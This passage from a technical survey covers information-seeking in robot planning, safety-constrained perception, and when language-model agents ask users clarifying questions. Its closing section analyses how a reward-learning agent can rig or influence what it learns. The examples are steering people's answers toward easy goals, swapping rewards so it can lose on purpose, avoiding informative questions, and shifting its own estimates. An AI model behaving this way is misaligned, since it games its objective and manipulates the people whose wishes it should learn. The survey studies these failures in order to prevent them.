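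They also added random disturbances of up to an eighth of each action's full range, which the theorem does not cover, and SOOPER still stayed within its limits. That is encouraging, but it tests how SOOPER handles noise more than how it handles situations its model hasn't learned. On the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the networks' predictions got much worse while their disagreement fell. SOOPER's neural version uses disagreement to decide both where to explore and when to be cautious, so on such a floor it would have less reason to explore and would switch to the cautious policy later.

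## How should a robot look around when moving is risky?

The agents in the last two sections mostly learn facts that stay the same, such as how far a robot travels while braking. A robot also has to keep track of things that change, such as its own position or whether someone has just walked into the next aisle. To do this, it chooses where to stand and where to point its sensors. Getting a better view often requires moving, which risks an accident.

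Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross an aisle it cannot see into. In any second, a person enters an empty aisle with probability 1% and leaves an occupied one with probability 4%. If the robot sees for certain that the aisle is empty, the chance that someone is there rises to 8% after ten seconds and 19% after a minute, close to the long-run figure of 20%.

The robot's model is a POMDP, in which it updates its belief b after each action a and observation y:

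b′(s′) ∝ p(y | s′, a) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over old states s updates the belief to account for how the state may have changed, and the other factor corrects it using the observation. Belief-space planning treats the belief as the robot's state and chooses actions based on how the belief is likely to change and where the robot is likely to end up.

### Rewarding a belief

An ordinary reward r(s, a) depends on the true state, so the planner averages it over the belief b, giving Σ b(s) r(s, a). For any fixed plan, the expected total reward is linear in the belief. The value of the best available plan is the maximum of these linear functions, so it bends upwards wherever the best plan changes. An observation splits the belief into possible posteriors whose average is the old belief. Looking helps only if those posteriors lie on different sides of a bend, since otherwise the same plan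 is best whatever the robot sees.

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, let the designer reward the belief directly. Their model, the ρ-POMDP, replaces r(s, a) with a function ρ(b, a), for example

ρ(b) = log₂(number of states) − H(b)

where H(b) is the entropy of the belief. For the aisle, ρ is 0.28 at a 20% chance of a person and 1 at certainty. The curve bends everywhere, so anything that is expected to shift the belief earns a reward, whether or not it affects a later choice.

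If the reward ρ is a convex function of the robot's belief, the value of the best plan is provably convex too. Planners that need piecewise-linear functions can therefore still be used if ρ is approximated by a set of its tangents, and the resulting error is bounded.

Araya-López and colleagues defend rewarding information directly because designers sometimes separate gathering information from acting on it. For example, a surveillance robot may have to report what it sees to a guard whose decisions are not in the model. They are responding to the objection that information is only ever useful for some other goal, so a properly specified problem would never need to reward it.

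A related method rewards the robot for correctly predicting the state. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* that the two methods are equivalent when ρ is piecewise linear. For example, with two states and tangents at 30% and 70%, the robot in effect predicts the likelier state and receives a reward of about −0.36 if it is right and −1.20 if it is wrong.

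Neither version's reward depends on which state the robot is in. A robot that had fallen down a staircase would earn the full reward if it were certain of its position. Designers therefore usually combine the belief reward with one that depends on the state, as in the weighted sum of state reward and entropy in *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022). According to *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), belief rewards are still chosen by rules of thumb that vary with the environment. That paper instead derives one from active inference.

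### When greedy looking is nearly the best

A security system with 20 cameras that can process only five at a time has 15,504 possible sets of five to choose from. A greedy method picks the most informative camera first, then repeatedly adds the camera that contributes the most new information to those already chosen. It needs 90 evaluations to pick five.

Greedy selection, which adds the camera that provides the most new information at each step, works well if information has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. This means that a camera adds at least as much information to a small set of cameras as it would to a larger set containing the small one. Suppose the best five cameras would provide I* bits and the greedy set provides I so far. Adding all of the best five would contribute at least I* − I bits, so at least one of them must contribute at least a fifth of that. Each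 greedy pick therefore closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap, and after five picks at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original gap is left. George Nemhauser and co-workers proved in 1978 that greedy selection provides at least 63% of the most information possible, however many cameras the system may use.

Adding sensors gives diminishing returns if their errors are independent once the state is known, but may not otherwise. For example, if one sensor uses a secret code to report whether there is a leak and another reports the key, each is useless without the other, and a greedy method may pick neither.

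Satsangi and colleagues extended the guarantee from one choice to a sequence of choices about a changing state, under conditions that include submodularity. On data from cameras in a shopping mall, their greedy planner nearly matched existing planners with a fraction of the computation. They note that taking the observation that most reduces uncertainty now is usually enough when the state is fixed, but planning ahead can do better when it changes. Their main analysis assumes that choosing a camera does not affect the state, which is true of wall-mounted cameras.

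A robot uses resources to reach each viewpoint, and its position limits which viewpoints it can reach next. Suppose a robot can travel 10 m. A place 10 m to the north would provide 1.2 bits of information, and five places between 6 m and 10 m to the south would provide 1 bit each, with no overlap. A greedy robot, which chooses the single most informative place, goes north and gets 1.2 bits instead of 5. Ranking places by bits per metre would fix this case but fail in others.

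Singh, Krause and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Informative Sensing using Multiple Robots*, describe an earlier algorithm that has a guarantee for paths, but its running time grows as M^(log M) for M locations. With 200 locations and logarithms to base 2, that is more than 10¹⁷ steps. They made the algorithm practical by dividing the area into cells and discarding unpromising routes early, and tested the result on a river and a lake. They also proved that planning for several robots one after another loses little information. If the method for one robot finds at least half of the best possible information, the team finds at least a third.

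Planning the most informative path is NP-hard, and common shortcuts consider only a few of the possible routes. *An Efficient Beam Search Algorithm for Active Perception in Mobile Robotics* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that keeps several promising paths to every location. The planner beat the best earlier methods by at least 20% in one or more of three simulated tasks. In all this work, the budget limits time, energy or distance rather than harm.

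### Is a better view worth the trip?

The robot at the aisle faces a 20% chance that someone is there. If it crosses while a person is in the aisle, it hits them 5% of the time, so crossing without looking has a 1% risk of hitting someone. It could first go to a spot where its camera correctly detects whether the aisle is occupied 90% of the time. It would then wait if the camera showed a person and cross at once if not.

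If the trip to that spot has a 0.1% risk of its own, the total is

0.1% + 20% × 10% × 5% = 0.2%

The detour cuts the risk to a fifth. But if the only spot with this view is beside an open loading dock, where the trip has a 1.5% risk of a fall, the total risk is 1.6% and the robot would be safer crossing blind. The view provides 0.36 bits in both cases, so the robot can't use the amount of information to decide which trip to make.

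The same safe detour can raise the risk if there is little to find out. At a time of day when the chance that a person is present is 1%, crossing blind has a risk of 0.05%, and the detour doubles it to about 0.1%.

If the robot takes ten seconds to get from the viewpoint to the crossing, someone may walk in after it has looked. When there is a 20% chance that a person is there at the start, this raises the total risk of the safe detour from 0.2% to about 0.46%.

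### Looking under a safety limit

A robot can respond to uncertainty by gathering more information or by moving cautiously. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, tested a controller that only does the second. It updates its belief from camera images, but its objective does not reward getting a better view.

Its safety limit uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes. For each candidate movement, the controller simulates the next 0.6 seconds under several guesses about the world and records the smallest safety margin, M, in each simulation. It then requires

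CVaR_β(−M) ≤ 0

At β = 0.9, the average margin in the worst 10% of cases must not be negative. With 20 equally likely guesses, margins of −1 mm and +3 mm in the worst two would pass because they average +1 mm. This limit implies a probability of at least β that the margin stays non-negative, and it also takes into account how bad the failures are.

In simulation, a robot arm had to push a box into a slot with 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, while its estimate of the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 mm. Over 11 trials per setting, it succeeded in six (55%) at β = 0.5 and nine (82%) at β = 0.95, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of trials with unwanted contact fell from 27% to zero. A controller that planned for only the average slot position reportedly succeeded in 50% of trials, which is impossible with 11 trials. At β = 0.5, the main controller's own estimate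 stayed within the safety limit in a run with severe contact, and the highest simulated force at that setting was 1,118 newtons, against an intended limit of 80. The controller also needed about 1.2 seconds to plan each 0.05-second step.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, add deliberate looking. Their robot has to reach a goal and avoid a danger zone without knowing exactly where it is. It represents its belief by thousands of particles, each a guess at its position. Three controllers share the work:

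1. One steers towards the goal as if the average of the particles were the true position.
2. Another changes that command as little as possible, while making sure that the robot is on course to locate itself. It uses a function learned by trial and error in simulation, which falls as the robot gets closer to knowing where it is.
3. A safety filter makes the smallest further change that keeps nearly all the particles out of the danger zone.

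The robot measures its uncertainty by the radius of a ball, centered on the average position, that should contain the true position with, say, 99% probability. With 999 particles, the radius is the distance from the center to the 990th closest particle. Vahs and colleagues avoided entropy because, for equally weighted particles, the simple entropy estimate depends only on the number of particles. For 2,000 particles it is 7.6 nats, whether they are packed together or scattered across the room.

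They tested every combination in 100 runs per task. In the first task, the robot moves along a line and gets its most accurate readings at the edge of the danger zone. In the second, it moves in two dimensions and measures its distance from an antenna.

| Controller | Line: reached goal | Line: stayed safe | Line: both | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 33% |
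| Goal and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% |
| Goal and information | 100% | 3% | 3% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Best tree-search planner | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% |

On the line, seeking information without the filter was disastrous because the best place to look was next to the danger. Using the filter without seeking information kept the robot safe but often useless. The comparison with the tree-search planners is weaker because they limit average cost and were designed for a slightly different problem.

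In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. Allowing it to delay doing so shortened its average path from 7.19 m to 4.22 m, but raised the share of unsafe runs from 3% to 12%. Vahs and colleagues also ran the controllers on a real robot that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The robot first touched a wall to work out where it was, then made its way through a narrow corridor.

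The filter can block movements that would provide information. In one simulated run, the robot's belief split into separate clusters after a bump, and the filter then held the robot still until time ran out. Having the robot switch to the most informative direction after one second without progress got it moving again, though there is no proof that this always works.

### Letting information give way

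Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *SemSafe-3DGS*, make information a requirement that the robot may break at a price. Their robot builds a map out of thousands of fuzzy blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. At each moment it chooses the command u, and a shortfall δ, that minimise

½ ‖u − planned command‖² + ½ λδ²

subject to two conditions. The command must satisfy the collision limit, which never gives way. It must also keep the expected information on course for a set threshold, but may fall short by δ. A larger λ makes the robot less willing to fall short.

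The robot counts information only about blobs near its planned path, with a wider margin where the path runs close to hazards, so it has no reason to study a storeroom it will not enter. In a simulated building it reached its goal in 74 seconds, compared with 82 for the team's earlier method and 103 for a version that did not seek information. The paths were almost equally long, but the robot slowed down less because it had better information about its surroundings.

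With the collision limit, the robot stayed safe in 98.75% of runs across four simulated scenes under a cautious setting, and in 99.25% under a less cautious one. An earlier method stayed safe in 99.5% of runs but took at least 30 times as long to compute. On a real wheeled robot, the clearance measure never fell below 4.6 cm during a 38-second run.

The robot can also give some objects more weight by multiplying their clearance by a factor below 1, so that a person influences its path more than a box at the same distance. But a clearance of zero stays zero after multiplication, so the factor does not by itself make the robot keep further away from people.

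The collision limit covers only blobs in the map. A person in an unseen aisle has no blob, so the limit would not stop the robot from driving in. If the robot has also dropped its information requirement because looking was awkward, it crosses the aisle without looking first.

### Making safety the question

Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, ask for information about safety itself. Their monitor watches a robot through sensors that it can query only one at a time. Let W be 1 if the robot has failed or will fail within the next k steps, and 0 otherwise. The monitor learns to choose queries that minimise

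average H(W | readings so far) + α × total cost of the queries

To predict W, it removes from its belief the probability that the robot has already failed, moves the rest one step forward and removes any new failures. The probability left after k steps is the chance of staying safe.

In the test, a simulated robot carried a chemical between laboratories on a map of 45 places while obstacles moved around. Ten sensors each covered a few places and missed what was there 15% of the time. The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

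| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained monitor | Perfect knowledge of the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

The monitor closed about 70% to 75% of the gap between random queries and perfect knowledge, with a lower total query cost than the random monitor. Fifteen steps ahead, much of the remaining error is aleatoric, because the obstacles' later movements are uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the present. Udupa and Fu did not compare their monitor with one that seeks information about the whole state, so we can't tell from this test how much the choice of target helped.

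The monitor does not steer the robot, which matters because entropy is as low when failure is certain as when safety is certain. A robot that moved to minimise this objective could do well by crashing, since W would then certainly be 1.

### Which arrangement is safest?

Suppose a robot at the aisle maximises information under a limit on total risk. With a limit of 0.5%, it may take the safe detour but not the one beside the loading dock. With a limit of 2%, it would also accept the dock detour, which has a risk of 1.6%, even though crossing blind has a risk of only 1%, because the limit caps the risk without making the robot reduce it.

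A robot whose information requirement can be relaxed would be less likely to get stuck, but it may stop looking when a hazard is close, which can be when it most needs to see. A relaxable requirement suits places where the robot already has a fair map and extra information mainly saves time. The requirement should be stricter where the robot cannot act safely until it knows more, as in the tasks of Vahs and colleagues.

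A robot that seeks information about safety still needs a limit on its movements, as at the footbridge. The obvious approach is to combine the two, seeking information about safety while staying within a safety limit. Bottero and colleagues' method does this when it tests a machine's settings, but none of the four systems does quite the same for a moving robot.

### When the sensor model is wrong

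All these guarantees concern the robot's belief. Vahs and colleagues assume that the particles are independent draws from the correct posterior, that the filter can always find an acceptable command, and that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Enwerem and colleagues prove their result for an exact calculation, but their working controller uses 16 guesses, so at β = 0.95 the "worst 5%" is a single guess. They warn that this controller is not guaranteed to stay within the limit.

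The guarantees also weaken quickly with time. If a robot takes five measurements a second, a 99% guarantee of safety between consecutive measurements falls to 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, over ten seconds. In the wall-bumping task, Vahs and colleagues had to lower the figure to 90% because the robot would not otherwise move, which reduces the ten-second guarantee to about 0.5%. In experiments, the robot stayed safe in up to 97% of runs, far above the guarantee. For Enwerem and colleagues' controller at β = 0.95, the guarantee reaches zero after 20 steps, or one second.

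A wrong sensor model does more damage because, as with the broken gas sensor, the robot cannot detect the error from its own calculations. Suppose a shelf hides the aisle from the viewpoint, so the camera's reading does not depend on whether anyone is there. The robot still treats the camera as 90% accurate. After three quick looks that show nobody, it puts the chance of a person at 0.03% and the risk of crossing at 0.0017%. The true figures are still 20% and 1%, so the robot has underestimated the risk by a factor of almost 600.

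Rewarding the robot for gaining information makes this worse. It expects to gain 0.36 bits from the blocked view but only 0.18 bits from another viewpoint where the camera is actually right 80% of the time, so it prefers the blocked view, which is useless.

Vahs and colleagues size the ball with conformal prediction. This method can use errors recorded on a real machine, but they apply it to the particles, so it cannot detect that the particles are in the wrong place. Comparing predicted positions with measured ones would catch many such faults if the tests resembled the conditions of use. Enwerem and colleagues did not test their controller with a wrong model, and the other two teams ran too few real-robot trials to show how often a wrong model would cause an accident.

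## When should an agent ask people instead of acting?

A robot's sensors can show whether an aisle is empty, but not whether anyone still wants the boxes stored there. The robot has to ask someone to find that out. The formula for expected information gain still applies if the unknown θ is what a person wants, the action a is a question and the observation y is the answer. Unlike a mentor who acts in the agent's place, the person only answers the question and leaves the action to the agent.

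Asking people for information rarely causes damage, but it takes up their time, and their answers can mislead the agent. An agent that gets its goals from people may also have a reason to influence what they say.

### Asking only what would change the plan

In active reward learning, the agent does not know its reward function, and each hint about it takes time or effort to get. For example, a person might rate a situation or say which of two clips shows better behaviour. Many methods aim to learn the reward function equally well everywhere. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) instead presents a method for finding a good policy with as few questions as possible.

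In one example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It can make only four moves, and only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends on the apple and the corn. The robot needs to ask only about those two foods instead of all four.

Their method, IDRL, keeps a set of candidate policies, each roughly the best one for some reward function drawn from the agent's beliefs. Let G(π) be the agent's uncertain estimate of the return from policy π. Before each question, IDRL makes two choices:

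π₁, π₂ = the pair with the highest H( G(π₁) − G(π₂) )

q = the question with the highest I( answer; G(π₁) − G(π₂) )

Suppose one route collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot's uncertainty about the reward for each has a variance of 1, and its uncertainty about the reward for the cherry has a variance of 4. A robot trying to learn the whole reward function would ask about the cherry first. But the difference in reward between the routes has a variance of 2, which a rating of the cherry wouldn't change. An exact rating of the apple would reduce that variance to 1, providing half a bit of information about the difference.

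Lindner and colleagues chose this target over the identity of the best policy partly because it hardly matters which of two almost equally good policies is better. They tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the regret after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
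| IDRL, candidates chosen once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated for every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Seeking information about the whole reward function was no better than asking random questions. IDRL took about 40 hours of computing when it updated its candidates every time, compared with two or three hours for the simpler methods. A version with neural networks learned faster on average across standard simulated tasks, but did worse than asking random questions on a few of them.

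An agent using IDRL learns only about what promising policies involve. If someone moved a wall and the only remaining route led to the pear, the robot would not know whether the person could eat it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward function may not suit other environments. They also assume that the agent can try out policies freely, which is not true of a robot that can injure someone.

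### How a language model can choose a question

Researchers have since applied similar calculations to language models, whose users often leave out details. A user's wishes do not come as a short list of hypotheses, so the model has to generate the list itself. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a method that repeats five steps:

1. The model proposes a varied set of hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. It checks each against every earlier answer and discards those that conflict. The rest get equal weight.
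2. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question and each hypothesis θₙ, it predicts the probability of every possible answer.
4. A program uses these probabilities to estimate each question's expected information gain, and asks the question with the highest estimate.
5. The answer joins the conversation, and the cycle starts again.

The estimate for question x is

EIG(x) ≈ H( average of p(y | θₙ, x) ) − average of H( p(y | θₙ, x) )

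This is the formula for disagreement in an ensemble, with hypotheses in place of networks. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the model has to identify a famous person. Asking whether the person is European has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain given the person's identity, so the expected information gain is 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, so the expected gain is only about 0.01 bits. Like the images on a noisy television, the answer is hard to predict but provides almost no useful information.

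They tested the method on Twenty Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the target by the end of the game.

| How the model chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Split its hypotheses as evenly as possible | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Judged for itself which candidate question was best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
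| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six models, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over having the model write questions directly. Without the check in step 1, the model kept proposing hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out, and using the same information-gain formula did worse than using no formula in two of the three categories. All six models date from 2024, so newer ones may benefit less.

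In another test, the model asked five questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings, but the improvement was smaller. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer was no better than having the model write questions directly. An answer can be hard to predict but give little information about the user's taste in films, as with their favourite ice cream.

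### Learning when to ask

An agent that uses software tools also has to decide whether to ask at all. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, to watch another agent handle customer requests for a shop or an airline. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the customer something or stays silent. Its reward in training was

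log p(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log p(true goal | conversation)

divided by the length of the goal. Silence earns zero, so a question pays only if the answer makes the true goal easier to predict.

Averaged over five agents, the clarifier raised the success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps in total. The improvement amounts to about two more successes in the 115 shop tasks and three more in the 50 airline tasks. An untrained clarifier with almost five times as many parameters slightly lowered the success rate. With one agent, a clarifier trained with the full reward raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%, while one trained without the subtraction in the reward lowered it to 12.8%.

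That agent succeeded only 18.0% of the time even when it was given the customer's complete goal at the start, so most of its failures had causes other than not knowing the goal. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, success peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell, probably because the extra conversation distracted the agent.

A shopping agent can lack confidence because a shop sells forty similar shirts, or because the user never mentioned a colour. It should ask the user only in the second case. To separate the two, Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts the agent to report both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request. The agent asks when its uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5. This differs from separating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, a distinction that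 becomes unclear in a conversation because uncertainty about a user's unstated preference is irreducible if the agent has to act now, but reducible if it can ask.

Matsnev removed details from half the requests in two sets of tasks and measured F1, a score that is high only if the agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. On household tasks, the average F1 over five models was 73% higher when agents reported a second number along with their confidence than when they reported confidence alone. But GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the incomplete household requests and about 10% of the incomplete shopping requests. Reporting the second number also seemed to distract the agents, whose average success rate over all the tests was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for agents that reported only their confidence.

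### Is the question worth the interruption?

In Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, the agent treats questions, document searches and tool calls as different ways of buying information. It chooses among them by expected free energy, the score used in active inference. If the agent has no preference between the possible answers, this reduces to expected information gain. Dutta and colleagues prove that an agent minimising its remaining entropy plus the cost of asking, looking one step ahead, should ask when

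expected information gain > λ × cost

where λ sets how many units of information justify one unit of cost. They also give a rule that uses the value of information instead. The two rules can disagree, as they would about the gas sensor.

Suppose someone asks an office assistant to delete an old project folder and write a summary of it. The assistant doesn't know which of eight equally likely summary formats the person wants, and choosing a wrong one has a loss of 1. There is also a 5% chance that the folder holds the only copy of something important, in which case deleting it has a loss of 200. Keeping the folder always has a loss of 2. Each question interrupts the person, which has a loss of 1.

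Without asking, the assistant should keep the folder, because the expected loss is 2 from keeping it and 10 from deleting it. If it asks, it can delete the folder 95% of the time and keep it otherwise, which reduces the expected loss by 1.90, to 0.10. Asking about the format reduces the expected loss by 0.875, the entire expected loss from guessing.

| Question | Information | Loss avoided | Value after the cost of asking |
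|---|---|---|---|
| Which format do you want? | 3 bits | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| Is anything in the folder still important? | 0.29 bits | 1.90 | 0.90 |

The format question provides ten times as much information as the folder question, but it is not worth asking. If the assistant interrupted only for questions that provide at least 1 bit of information, it would ask about the format and never about the folder.

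An assistant that maximizes value of information asks the right question here, but, like one that minimizes regret, it weighs harm against other losses instead of ruling it out. Suppose the chance that the folder matters is only 0.5%. Deleting it then has an expected loss of 1, less than the loss from keeping it. Asking would reduce the expected loss by 0.99, slightly less than the loss from interrupting the user, so the assistant would delete the folder without asking. Over 1,000 such requests, it would delete an important folder about five times.

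*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a language-model agent that follows this kind of rule. The agent estimates the value of information for each candidate question and subtracts the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

The agent was tested on a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 and diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10. In one pair of examples, each question subtracted 0.05 from the reward. The agent stopped asking about the animal after eight questions, when a separate estimate of its confidence was only 55%, and guessed correctly. With the patient, it kept asking after its confidence in a wrong diagnosis reached 90%, and found the right one after 13 questions. An agent that always stopped at 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions about the animal and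 misdiagnosed the patient.

The table shows the agent's average payoff with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The alternatives include asking a fixed number of questions and stopping at a fixed level of confidence, with the best setting picked afterwards for each cost.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
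| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost of asking, the agent did worse than the best alternative, which was never to ask. The agent could also have chosen never to ask, so with accurate estimates it should have done at least as well on average, and it must therefore have overvalued its questions.

The agent also looks only one question ahead. If 100 animals are equally likely, one yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, which is worth 0.01. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an agent that calculated this exactly would not ask the first question, even though seven questions that each halved the list would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. In Dong and colleagues' example, the model's estimate of the opening question's value was 0.26, so an inflated estimate may be why the agent kept playing.

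### When the evidence is misleading

Agents often search for documents instead of asking someone, and the documents can be wrong. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of the correct answer to a question with two possible answers, and a misleading page lowers its confidence to 50%. The entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the information gain is −0.53 bits if measured as a fall in entropy. The gain is +0.74 bits if measured by KL divergence, which would reward the agent for being misled.

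*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai et al., 2026) treats a negative gain as a useful penalty in training because it discourages searches that confuse the model. But the penalty would also apply to accurate information that makes the model less certain. When the chance of a gas leak was 10%, a genuine alarm would have made the robot less certain, even though it needed that information.

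False confidence is harder to detect. If the agent starts at 50% and a false page makes it 95% sure of the wrong answer, its entropy falls by 0.71 bits, so a reward for reducing entropy would encourage it to find more such pages. Hu and colleagues therefore train the model with

log p(correct answer | with the page) − log p(correct answer | without it)

In this case the reward is −3.3 bits. They also reward correct final answers, and report an average improvement of up to 5.4% over other retrieval-based methods. Like the reward for Deng and colleagues' clarifier, this one requires knowing the right answer, which is possible in training but not when the agent is in use. The agent must therefore learn during training which sources to trust, because a false page can reduce its entropy as much as a true one.

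### Can the agent influence the answer?

In the experiments by Lindner, Choudhury, Deng and Matsnev, programs with fixed goals answered the questions, so nothing the agent said could change what the simulated person wanted. Real people can change their minds, and an agent rewarded for satisfying their wishes may do better if they want something easy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child expects a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if the goal is to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child should ask the mother. This holds even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 from asking the father. The child learns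 nothing from the answer and has chosen the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

An agent cannot gain by influencing what it learns if the learning process is what Armstrong and colleagues call *uninfluenceable*. This means that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has seen and done, and the sum is over the possible worlds μ. Each world has its own probabilities for R, and the agent's actions cannot alter them but can only help it learn which world it is in. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one then reveals the same fact.

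A weaker condition, *unriggable*, requires only that the agent cannot change the reward function it expects on average. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why this is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

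Maximising expected information gain does not enforce either condition. The coin toss gives the chess agent 1 bit about its reward function whether or not it makes the swap, so an information bonus would not discourage the swap. The child can predict both parents' answers, so asking either yields zero bits, and the bonus would not discourage asking the mother. Choudhury and colleagues note that the formula assumes the agent's current beliefs about θ do not depend on which question it asks, but maximising the formula does not make that assumption true.

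Seeking information can lead an agent to attribute preferences to people who have none. Suppose someone has no preference between two designs. If the agent insists on a choice, the person picks one at random, and the agent counts the answer as 1 bit of information about the person's wishes. If the agent allowed the reply "I don't mind", which it expects, it would gain no information. The agent would therefore insist on a choice and then act on a preference the person never had.

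An agent of this kind may also avoid asking. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asked, it gave each career equal weight. It took the banker's money without asking, for an apparent reward of 4.9 and a true reward of −0.1. The answer would have replaced an easy goal with a hard one, so asking had a negative expected value for the agent, which free information normally cannot have.

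Language-model agents could develop a similar bias by accident. Dong and colleagues' agent prompts the model for new probabilities after each imagined answer, and nothing guarantees that these are consistent with the old ones. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to the user wanting the cheapest flight. It rates "yes" and "no" as equally likely answers to some question, and would raise the probability to 90% after "yes" but lower it only to 30% after "no". The average is 60%, so asking the question would, on average, raise the agent's estimate that the user wants the cheapest flight. If that flight is also the easiest to book, the agent has a reason to ask in order to shift its estimate rather than to learn what the user wants. Designers can check for this by comparing the average with the original probability, although the chess agent would pass such a test.

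Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent pursue the goal it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. For example, its goal could be whatever its owner would have written on a note in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but doing so doesn't help it learn what the owner would have written. In the simulation where both parents say "doctor", such an agent collected the stethoscope at once and earned 0.9.

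The designer has to define the default precisely, and the agent has to estimate what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may want to be able to modify the process in case they specified it badly, but this gives the agent a reason to influence which changes they make.
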